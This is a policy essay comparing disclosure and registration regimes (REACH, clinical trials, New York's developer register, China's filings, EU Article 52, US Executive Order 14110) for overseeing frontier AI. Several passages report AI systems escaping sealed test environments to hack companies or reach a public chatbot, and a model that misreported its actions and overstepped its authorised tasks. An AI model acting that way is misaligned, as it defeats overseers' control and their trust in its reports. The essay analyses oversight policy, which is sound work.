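A company that registers a chemical under REACH must describe the chemical's identity and uses and supply safety and toxicological data. The European Chemicals Agency first checks that the file is complete, which doesn't establish whether the studies are sound. For some files, its staff then examine the data themselves in a compliance check. In these checks, the agency has repeatedly found that required safety information was missing or inadequate. It often selects files because it suspects a gap, so their failure rate would overstate the problem across the register. Still, a chemical can have a registration number and a complete-looking file even though nobody has properly established how dangerous it is.

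The US Federal Select Agent Program covers laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins. According to McKernon and colleagues, a laboratory must disclose which agents it will handle, who has access to them and how it keeps them safe and secure. Inspectors then verify this information, and the government runs background checks on key staff. This registration is close to licensing, because a laboratory needs approval before it may hold the agents.

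Inspections address the main weakness of the REACH files, that the company writes its own account. It is much harder to tell whether the programme has prevented a disaster. Every laboratory that lawfully holds these agents is in it, so there is no good comparison group, and the worst accidents are rare enough that a period without one is weak evidence that the programme works. Even if the true chance of a disaster were 14% a year, which most people would consider appalling, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in twenty years.

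### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because lawmakers must identify the right information, companies must present it usefully, and readers must notice it, understand it and apply it to a decision. More detail makes a form harder to read, but less detail may leave out what matters. Readers must also divide their attention among all the forms they receive. They called the result a "spectacular failure", a phrase that Ho and colleagues quote. Simpler forms don't satisfy Ben-Shahar and Schneider either, though they once described the Los Angeles grades as an effective "emblem of simplification" before becoming sceptical of the 20% fall in illness.

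The restaurant evidence supports their scepticism about health more than their claim about readers. Diners did react to the grades. When San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp, *Digitizing Disclosure* found that purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

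Evidence from healthcare supports the critique better. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that report cards on nursing homes had a minimal effect on patients' choices. They also cite a study that concluded that report cards on heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients.

The critique only partly fits the other cases. A family living near a chemical plant may well be unable to interpret a figure in tonnes, but investors and journalists could use the TRI. Clinical trial results go mainly to doctors and researchers, and the main failure has been that sponsors don't post them. The REACH files also have expert readers, and the problem is what companies put in them. The critique barely applies to the Select Agent Program, because its inspectors don't depend on members of the public making better choices.

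Many of the intended readers of frontier AI filings are officials and specialists, so the filings are more likely to fail the way the trial registry and the REACH files have, by being late or inadequate while the authorities tolerate it.

### Conditions for success, applied to AI

Disclosure changed conduct most clearly when its readers could cost the discloser money. Investors sold shares in polluters, and diners avoided restaurants with poor grades. AI developers are only partly exposed to this pressure. A privately held developer has no daily share price, and investors in a very large listed company may overlook a worrying safety report amid news about sales. Investors would also care about a catastrophe mainly to the extent that the company would have to pay for it.

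Polluters and restaurants also had to report on a common scale. TRI figures are in units of weight, and Los Angeles inspectors used a single scoring system, so readers could compare one polluter or restaurant with another. AI developers can report training compute, dates and ownership in comparable terms, but not yet the danger a model poses, because they use different tests. There are also so few developers that statistical comparison is nearly useless, as there is no large industry average to compare a company against. However, one official could read every document in full, which would be impractical with thousands of restaurants.

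The trial registry's main achievement depended on people committing themselves before they knew the results. AI developers could do the same by recording, before a training run, which dangerous capabilities they will test for, how they will test for them, and what score would make them delay release. The frameworks that California and New York require go some way towards this, but a developer can revise its framework later. A company that chooses its tests after seeing how the model performs has the same freedom that heart researchers had before 2000.

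Outsiders also need to be able to tell which reports are missing. DeVito and colleagues could identify every overdue trial because the registry records when each one ended. New York's list of developers doesn't have to include their models or training runs, so a reader can't use it to work out which reports should exist. Missing incident reports are even harder to spot, because incidents don't happen on a schedule.

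Filing rates were highest where the sponsor wanted something from the agency that received the filing. Among trials behind drug approvals, results reporting reached 100%, compared with 64% across all covered trials in 2019. New York grants no such approvals to AI developers, so it has less leverage. Its maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. But these developers are big companies with legal departments, and large, experienced sponsors were by far the best at reporting trials. Most developers will probably submit the required forms on time. A regulator will likely find it harder to make sure the forms are candid and complete.

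The older cases also had outcomes that researchers could count, such as emissions, revenue and hospital admissions. Even so, the salmonella outbreak was enough to overturn the best-known result, and a 20% fall in illness would have been hard to detect reliably. Evaluators will not be able to judge the frontier AI laws by counting catastrophes, because with luck there will be none whether or not the laws work. They would have to look for smaller signs, such as a release that a developer postponed because of a test it had promised to publish, or a near miss that led another company to fix the same fault.

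## Registers of developers and models

A government can register the companies that build AI, the models they build, or both. McKernon and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both for medical devices, requiring each manufacturer to register its establishment and list its devices. If a pacemaker is faulty, an official can use the registration to find the company and the device list to see what else it sells.

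The difference matters for AI too. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, sells four models, and one proves unexpectedly good at designing viruses. A register of companies lists Larkfield's phone number, while a register of models also shows an official when the model came out and which other developers have trained something similar.

Either kind of register can become a licence if the authority gains the power to refuse or remove an entry for reasons other than faulty paperwork. A scheme can be called a register and still work as a licence. Doctors, for example, are on a register, and a doctor who is struck off can't practise. McKernon and colleagues distinguish licensing from mandatory standards, which are rules about how to do something and which an authority may enforce only after a product's release.

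### The proposed national register of models

The most detailed proposals are for registers of models. Hadfield and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an American register could start in a secure office inside an existing department, such as Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Developers would describe their large models in confidence, without handing over the weights or the training data. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would at least lose its registration and the right to sell the model.

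Customers would do most of the enforcement, because using an unregistered model would be illegal. Hadfield compares them with employers, who face penalties if they don't check that a new employee may work in the country. A hospital would have to check the register before using a large model, so a developer that skipped registration would lose its business customers even if regulators didn't know it existed. The rule would also affect foreign developers with no office in the country, because their customers there would have to check. McKernon and colleagues would give each model an identifier and its developer a digital certificate, and they would allow buyers 6 to 12 months to adjust to the rule. They don't think it would be worth prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot built on an unregistered model.

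This works best when a model has a seller. If a company downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines, there may be no contract and nobody to ask for a certificate. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check registration in that case.

Hadfield's 2026 paper also adds what she calls an "off-switch". If buyers have to keep checking a model's registration, perhaps each time their software calls the model, the government can quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. In her example, one developer discloses a dangerous capability that others haven't yet evaluated. It isn't clear whether she would suspend the first developer's model or the others', but either way a company could lose its registration without having broken any filing rule, whereas in the 2023 version the stated ground for de-registration was a bad filing.

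Hadfield describes the scheme as disclosure without standards, and no model would have to meet a safety standard to be registered. But an office that can remove models for being too dangerous needs some idea of how much danger it will accept, and developers will try to guess that limit. Some may test less, or describe their results more vaguely, if a frank entry could mean losing the product.

#### When to register

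McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before deploying it publicly. They considered an earlier date, which has precedents. Drug companies register new drugs with the FDA before clinical trials begin, and nuclear facilities register from the design phase. But a developer can't report test results for an unfinished model, so early registration would fill the register with unreliable entries, many of them for models that would never be released.

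They accepted that a model could do harm before release, for example if its developer lost control of it during testing, and they wanted governments to be able to see models in development eventually. Leaving this to the long term now looks too relaxed. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several cases in which developers' agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments to hack other companies. If a model did this before its release, officials would find no entry for it on the proposed register. Developers could close most of this gap by filing a short entry at the start of training and completing it at release, so that no one would have to report results they don't yet have.

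#### What counts as a new model

A register of models needs a rule for telling one model from another. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models when it was published, and by 2024 the name could cover at least fifty. If each needed a full entry, the office would receive many near-duplicates. The FDA has the same problem with medicines, and it lets a company register several strengths of a drug together if the active ingredient is the same.

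McKernon and colleagues would similarly allow one entry for a model family. The developer would give full details only for the versions that rank highest on each of four measures: size, training compute, amount of training data, and specific dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help. A new version would need full details if it exceeded the family's previous highest level on any of these measures by, say, 20%. Otherwise, the developer would report only its name.

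Suppose Larkfield's registered model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A version trained with 3.5 × 10^26, about 17% more, needs only a name, while one trained with 3.7 × 10^26, about 23% more, needs a complete entry. But the proposal compares each version with the previous best, so the baseline rises with every release. Four successive increases of 19% would double the training compute (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0) without ever requiring a complete entry on that measure. It would be safer to compare each version with the last one the developer described in full.

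Two other parts of the proposal limit the damage from grouping many models into one family. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would have to start a new family, because training methods improve and a later model can be far more capable with the same compute. Developers would also have a reason not to group models too broadly, since the strictest requirement on any member of a family, such as a higher level of security, would apply to all of them.

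Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports proposed by the US Commerce Department in 2024 would put constant pressure on companies for little extra information. They also thought annual entries would be out of date well before the next update. Six months is a reasonable guess. At the pace of releases in 2026, an entry could still fall one or two models behind if the 20% rule let the developer report only names.

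#### Fines and secrecy

McKernon and colleagues prefer to fine developers that don't comply a percentage of their annual turnover, because a fixed sum that would ruin a university team might be negligible to a large technology company. They cite EU data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. In 2023, regulators used that law to fine Meta's Irish subsidiary €1.2 billion, which McKernon and colleagues put at around 2% of turnover.

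Only approved officials could see the entries, but anyone could use a public search page to check whether a particular model was registered. There are good security reasons for keeping entries private, since they might include the names of people with access to a model and test results that show how to misuse it.

McKernon and colleagues give a weaker reason when they say that a private register would be quicker to set up, partly because it would face less public scrutiny. Less scrutiny would also make the register easier to neglect. Outsiders caught the FDA neglecting its deadlines for trial results only because the trial registry is public. Nobody outside government could check a confidential register of models, so a legislature would need another way to find out whether officials were reading the entries, such as an annual count of entries, late updates and fines, which could be published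 without revealing confidential details.

### Registering AI agents

One model can run as many thousands of agents at once, buying goods, sending emails or signing contracts for different users. Hadfield argues that agents need their own register. She wants models registered mainly so that the government knows which ones exist, and agents registered mainly so that people who deal with them, such as a supplier with an unpaid invoice, can find out whom to sue.

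Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who suggested testing an advanced agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might hire people, set prices and sign supply contracts. If it then failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would have to find the person behind it. Hadfield wants agents to have a public, lasting and traceable identity, as registered companies do. She also thinks there's a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to own assets and be sued in their own names, which couldn't work without a register.

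A looser design came out of her August 2026 workshop. The AI Frontiers article proposes that agents register with private registries and receive an identifier that works like a number plate. A stranger couldn't read the owner's name from it but could ask the registry to trace the agent. The other party to a deal would decide how much to check, if anything. The scheme would need no new law or government body.

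In February, however, Hadfield had written that private schemes can manage relations only among their own members, and that relations with everyone else would require public registration. The two positions are consistent if the private scheme is a first step. In the meantime, the scheme would not help someone harmed by an unregistered agent.

AI agents can also be too numerous and short-lived to register by hand. An agent can split into versions, merge with others or make exact copies of itself, and the AI Frontiers article calls for identifiers that would work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds. Registration would have to be automatic, and the registry would have to record which agents descended from which.

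*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a plan by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach to make registration more attractive. A basic tier would give each agent an identifier. A standard tier would record the agent's function, the company responsible for it, the data it may use and how autonomous it is, and would give the company legal protections in return. The plan is sensible because drug trial sponsors reported their results most reliably when they wanted something from the FDA.

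Even a good register of agents would do little to stop an agent from breaking into a computer, because an intruder doesn't identify itself. Investigators traced the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to OpenAI without using a register. Registration would be more useful when an agent needs something, such as a bank account or rented chips, from a cautious provider that can refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

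### New York's register of companies

Hadfield wrote in a February paper that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI. New York's governor signed one into law the following month, but it registers companies and so does not address her complaint about models. Under section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, large frontier developers need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate any frontier model wholly or partly in New York (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

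As in Larkfield's case, the statement covers the company's names, addresses, three contacts and main owners. A private developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more. Many large public companies have no such owner, so a developer that listed many investors while private could have none to list after going public.

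A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owners or anything the developer reported changes materially. A new model doesn't require an early renewal because the statement covers only the company, so Larkfield could release five models between renewals without updating its entry. Officials would learn about those five from its transparency reports, but the register wouldn't list a sixth model that Larkfield kept for its own engineers.

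The state could fix this without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the full text of the act from the New York State Senate lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Adding one line to the form for the name and training date of each frontier model would turn the list of companies into a basic register of models.

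The law keeps the contacts' details off the public list of developers but doesn't say whether the public will see who owns each developer. It also puts no duty on customers, so a bank in Manhattan may lawfully buy services from a developer that never registered. This is the biggest difference from the proposals for a national register.

#### The penalty and the fee

A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Over a year, that comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.073% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million revenue line. A fine of 2% of revenue, the share that Meta's Irish subsidiary faced, would be at least $10 million for such a company.

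A company can't save money by staying off the register, because it would still owe its share of what the state spends on administering the act. The law divides these costs "pro rata" but doesn't specify the basis for each share. If the costs were $6 million a year and six developers split them equally, each would owe $1 million, nearly three times a full year of daily penalties.

The daily penalty is also in addition to any other penalty. National Law Review (2026) treats it as distinct from the attorney general's power to seek much larger penalties from a large developer that fails to "transmit a compliant document" the act requires. A disclosure statement appears to be such a document, so a company that refused to register might face both penalties, but the law is too new for a court to have ruled on this. A company could also dispute whether the daily penalty applies to it, because the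 penalty covers anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines.

Few companies are likely to risk openly breaking state law to avoid filing a short form. Doing so would worry their customers, insurers and potential shareholders. This is probably a stronger reason to comply with section 1428 than the penalty of $1,000 a day.

#### The office and the portal

The register belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, 50 days before the registration portal opened on 10 November. Gilman is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. Spangler reports that he will be deputy director and oversee the rollout of the act.

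According to The Paypers (2026), a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks. The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A small staff can manage a list of perhaps a dozen companies, but reading the technical documents that those companies must file or publish under the rest of the act will be harder.

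Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register through the portal. Infobae (2026) and The Paypers name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but neither reports that any company had done so. A state spokeswoman declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register.

The federal government may also challenge the register. President Trump's December 2025 executive order announced a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with his policy, and a White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of such laws would undermine American innovation. Section 1428 is probably one of the easier parts of the act to defend, since states already require companies to register before doing business there.

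### China's filings

China's scheme, which is older than any of these, lists algorithms based on their influence on the public. According to Convergence Analysis in 2024, a provider has to file if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The first rules were aimed mainly at content recommendation systems in apps like TikTok, but the duty to file now covers generative AI too.

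Training compute doesn't matter under this test. A simple recommendation system with a mass audience belongs on the register, while a far more capable model that a company uses only for its own research may not. The Chinese register is therefore of limited use as a template for tracking the most capable models, even though it is the most established.

Within ten days of publication, the provider must report its name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and a self-assessment. On this description, the scheme is a register, because the service is already running when the provider files.

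For generative AI, there is evidence that filing has come closer to asking for permission. Hadfield describes a draft Chinese security standard from 2024 that requires a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a question bank "correctly". Suppose the bank has 1,000 questions, the pass mark is 90%, and a company accurately reports that its model got 880 right. A pure register would list the model with its score of 88%. If the authority instead makes the company retrain the model before the public can use it, the filing requirement is in effect a licensing requirement.

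Hadfield includes China's system among "registration regimes" but later says that the draft standard governs "the licensing of AI models". A draft is weaker evidence of licensing than a record of refusals, because officials might adopt a pass mark and then approve every applicant. Still, it would be odd to set a pass mark without meaning to fail anyone, and "licence" seems the better word for a system that applies one before release.

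The questions also have a different purpose from the tests in a frontier AI framework. McKernon and colleagues write that the Chinese registry is mainly meant to manage generative AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption. Convergence Analysis thinks the registry's first purpose is to align algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. A model could therefore fail over a political answer even if it posed no catastrophic risk. China's experience can show that a government is able to collect filings from a large AI industry, but it is poor evidence that filings make advanced models safer.

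### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. The category includes systems used in critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement and migration. Entries contain little beyond basic details about the system and its provider. Convergence Analysis expected the database to serve mainly as a contact directory.

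The database lists finished systems, but not necessarily the models inside them. If a company uses Larkfield's model to build software that marks school exams, the software goes into the database under that company's name. Larkfield doesn't have to enter the model, and neither does a second company that uses it to write advertisements. An official who discovers a dangerous fault in the model therefore can't use the database to find every product that depends on it.

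The draft Act of 2023 came closer to a register of models, because its public database would have included large models such as those behind ChatGPT. The final Act instead requires notification for the largest models.

### A test for telling registration from licensing

A scheme is a licence rather than a register if the authority can use its control of the list to keep a model off the market when the developer has filed on time, paid what it owes and truthfully reported that the model is very dangerous. A register can still make it illegal to operate without an entry and impose large fines for late or false entries.

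| Scheme | What it lists | What follows an honest but alarming filing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 | Large models | The model stays on the list; a deceptive or inadequate filing can remove it | Register |
| McKernon and colleagues, 2024 | Families of models | The developer can release the model; officials may propose new rules | Register |
| Hadfield, 2026 | Frontier models | The model goes on the list, but the government can suspend it | Register at entry, licence afterwards |
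| New York, section 1428 | Companies | The developer carries on | Register |
| China, filing within ten days | Algorithms and services | The service is already running | Register |
| China, 2024 draft standard | Generative AI models | The model fails if too many answers are wrong | Licence, if failing blocks release |
| EU database | High-risk systems | The entry stands, but other parts of the Act may forbid the system | Register |
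| Agent identifiers in AI Frontiers | Agents and the people behind them | A bank or supplier may refuse to deal with the agent | Register |

In the EU, a high-risk AI system must meet safety requirements and go through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it does. These requirements would apply just as strictly without the database, so a provider with a perfect database entry could still break the law by selling a system that doesn't meet them. Similarly, a developer in New York could be properly registered and still have a model that breaks another law.

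Hadfield's scheme would let a developer start selling a model as soon as it has filed, and the government would have to find a reason to suspend it. Under an ordinary licence, the developer has to wait for approval, so an understaffed office holds up releases. If thirty entries arrived in a month and the office had time to examine ten, the other twenty models could be sold unexamined under her register but would have to wait under a licence. Her scheme is therefore less restrictive for developers than a licence before release, and riskier for the public. It would still give officials the power to suspend models, which New York's register doesn't.

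## Notice to governments of large training runs

A register like New York's lists companies, and the one McKernon and colleagues proposed would list a model only when its developer is about to release it. A government that wants to know about a model sooner can require notice of the training run.

### Why some duties start with training

A model's weights are worth stealing before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and a thief who took a late copy would have most of what the developer had paid for. A developer may also use a finished model in-house for months, as Larkfield did, or never sell it.

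A model can also cause trouble while it is still in training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent that OpenAI was training got round the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot on 20 September 2026. OpenAI's monitoring system issued an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

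Prior notice of the run wouldn't have stopped that agent, because no government office could have intervened in 15 minutes. At best, officials would already have known about the run and whom to call.

Governments can fairly easily require notice of large training runs. Few companies can afford one, and a company has to reserve chips and electricity well ahead, so it can't start one by accident. The drawback, as with early registration, is that the developer doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do, so the notice contains little information about the model's dangers.

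### Executive Order 14110

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and were good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

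Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report:

- training that was under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and who held the weights, and how they protected them;
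- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 didn't require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to report.

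The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. A cluster of that size would take less than 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. The order directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

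The overlap between reports of huge clusters and reports of training runs was the best part of the design. If a cluster's owner had reported it but nobody had reported a training run, officials would at least have known whom to ask.

The reports from developers and cluster owners were required under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the country's industrial capacity. Section 4.2 used the act only to collect information and gave officials no power to refuse a training run. The cloud provisions relied on a separate law on economic emergencies.

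### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024).

Under the proposal, a company that was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned to start one within six months, would have to email the bureau by the quarterly deadline (15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October). The same would apply to acquiring a large computing cluster. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects in the executive order and on anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, then seven days for each round of clarifying questions. Once it had no more runs or clusters to report, it would have to confirm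 this in each of the next seven quarters.

A company that decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 May wouldn't have had to report it until 15 July, 75 days into the run. But few companies could arrange such a large run in two weeks, so most runs would probably have appeared in the six-month forecast before they began.

#### Objections

The paperwork was fairly light. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split evenly among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. McKernon and colleagues still thought quarterly reports were too frequent.

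A more basic objection is that the Defense Production Act is an odd law to use for AI safety, since the companies concerned had mostly built their models for ordinary customers rather than the military. The bureau answered that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI models, and that the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could supply advanced models, whether these were reliable and secure enough for defence work, and what an enemy could do with them.

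This answer is convincing for questions about supply and security, but less so for self-replication tests on a model that no defence contractor plans to buy. The bureau could reply that a hostile state might steal that model. The act is broadly worded and gives the president a lot of discretion, so the rule might well have survived in court.

Compulsory reporting also faces a free-speech objection. President Trump's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) calls for a list of state AI laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order targets state laws, but a company could make the same argument against a federal duty to report. A confidential report of dates and computing power seems easier to defend than a compelled public statement about how dangerous a product is.

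Security may be the most practical worry, as it is for any detailed register. The answers would have described how each leading developer protected its weights, and the cluster reports would have given the locations of the largest data centres. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

### What remained after the repeal

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The proposed reporting rule never took effect. It was still a proposal in AGORA's entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which is based on a copy from November 2024.

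The government had collected the survey answers a year earlier, but they would soon be out of date. The repeal did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try the same approach as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, replaced the duty to notify the government with a voluntary approach. Its text in the Federal Register calls for a framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

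Officials could learn far more from using a model than from reading a form about it. But a developer can decline to give them access, and the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so the government may never see a model that its developer does not release.

### The EU's two-week clock

The EU's notification duty is in force. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk roughly means the possibility of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

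*Article 52*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second case matters more for large developers, because a company that reserves chips for a run of this size knows in advance that the model will meet the condition.

Suppose Larkfield's board approves its run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 8 February 2027, and the company intends to sell the model in Europe. Larkfield then has until 22 February to notify the Commission, although training doesn't start until April. Under the American proposal, its first notice would have been due on 15 April.

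#### Estimating compute in advance

The notice has to include an estimate of the compute and the method behind it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission's guidelines list two approaches, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. Larkfield can apply both to its plans before it starts training.

For the hardware estimate, Larkfield multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed it expects to achieve, and the length of the run. With 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each and 40% use, it gets 4 × 10^19 operations per second. Over 87 days, or about 7.5 million seconds, that comes to 3 × 10^26 operations.

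The architecture estimate can use a common rule of thumb for language models, which is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. By this rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 operations, which is again 3 × 10^26.

The estimates don't need to be very precise in Larkfield's case. Its run would pass 10^25 operations before the end of the third day, so even a 50% error wouldn't change whether the company has to notify. Precision matters for a company that plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and could end up above or below the threshold.

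#### Models that never reach the market

The Act is less clear about whether the duty covers a model that its developer doesn't plan to sell. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Read strictly, these definitions could exempt every model still in training, but then there would be little point in requiring notice once a developer knows that a model *will* meet the condition.

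The most sensible reading of the Act is that a developer must give early notice of a model it intends to sell in the EU. A developer that builds a model only for its own researchers has a fair argument that it owes no notice. This is a serious gap, because secret internal use is one of the main reasons to require notice at the training stage. The Commission's guidelines can't settle the question, because they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

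#### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company might try this if an expensive training run produced a disappointing model. The provider has to back up the claim, and if the Commission isn't persuaded, the model counts as one with systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and doesn't suspend the provider's other duties in the meantime.

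The Commission can also designate a model without receiving a notice. It may do so if it learns of a model whose provider should have given notice, and it may designate others on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

### The list that the Commission must publish

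Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. As of early October 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published one, and outsiders can't tell whether it keeps a list internally or which models are on it.

The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, it published a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. The article doesn't mention a list of models.

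The Commission could list the models that companies already sell and leave out the secret ones, so a developer's possible objection to seeing an unreleased product on the list is not a good reason to publish nothing. Nor is the chance that an early list would have left out well-known older models. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

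Outsiders can't check whether providers are notifying governments unless they can see the list of notified models. A journalist with the list could compare it with the models on sale and ask about any that were missing. The public registry of clinical trials allows this kind of check.

### What each government could learn

| | US, under the proposed Commerce rule | EU, under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
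| What triggers notice | A run above 10^26 operations, or a large computing cluster | A model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations |
| Who must notify | US companies and individuals, and anyone located in the US | Providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based |
| When | The next quarterly date, looking six months ahead | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the line |
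| What the first notice contains | The planned or current run or cluster | An estimate of compute and how the provider made it |
| Security of the weights | In answers due 30 days after the bureau's questions | Not in the notice |
| Red-team results | In the same answers | Not in the notice |
| What the public sees | Nothing | A list of models, once the Commission publishes it |
| Status | Never took effect | In force since August 2025 |

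The EU would usually be notified of training runs sooner than the United States, and of more of them, but the United States would have learned more about each run. The American questions covered what a security official would most want to know, such as who holds the weights and what went wrong in testing. The EU gets this kind of information through separate requirements, such as technical documentation and incident reports, or by requesting it.

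Companies also share information with the Commission voluntarily. *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, a Financial Express article relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their models' attacks on other companies before making the attacks public. This cooperation was useful, but a company under more pressure might not offer it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

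OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. OpenAI shelved the release, and the public learned why from the Wall Street Journal on 28 September. (The agent that reached a chatbot eight days earlier ran on a different model, according to Mint.)

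The model had therefore been trained, tested and judged unfit for release before the public knew about the problem. Duties that start with training should work best in cases like this.

Article 52 probably required OpenAI to notify the Commission at some point if it meant to release the model in Europe. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute, but a successor to its flagship model would almost certainly exceed 10^25 operations in total.

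The main doubt is whether GPT-6.1 Astra was legally a new model. The European Commission has said that different stages of a model's development "do not constitute different models". If OpenAI made GPT-6.1 by training GPT-6 further, it could argue that one notice covered both. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* notes that the guidelines give indicative criteria but no exhaustive method for deciding when a modification creates a new model. Even a separate notice would have given the Commission only a compute estimate and the method used to produce it, with no information about deception.

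The proposed Commerce rule could have revealed more if it had been in force. If OpenAI was conducting or planning a run above 10^26 operations for this model on 15 July, it would have reported the run that day. A smaller run that built on GPT-6 might not have triggered a notice, because the threshold applied to a single run and not to the model's cumulative total. But OpenAI could still have disclosed the smaller run if it had reported another run or cluster, because the bureau's questions covered all training of dual-use models.

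The bureau would also have asked for test results, including those on deception, which fit its category of safety and reliability. But OpenAI's answers to questions sent in late July would have been due in late August, possibly before it had finished testing. Unless the bureau followed up, OpenAI could have waited to report any later results until its next regular notice, due on 15 October, more than two weeks after the newspaper report.

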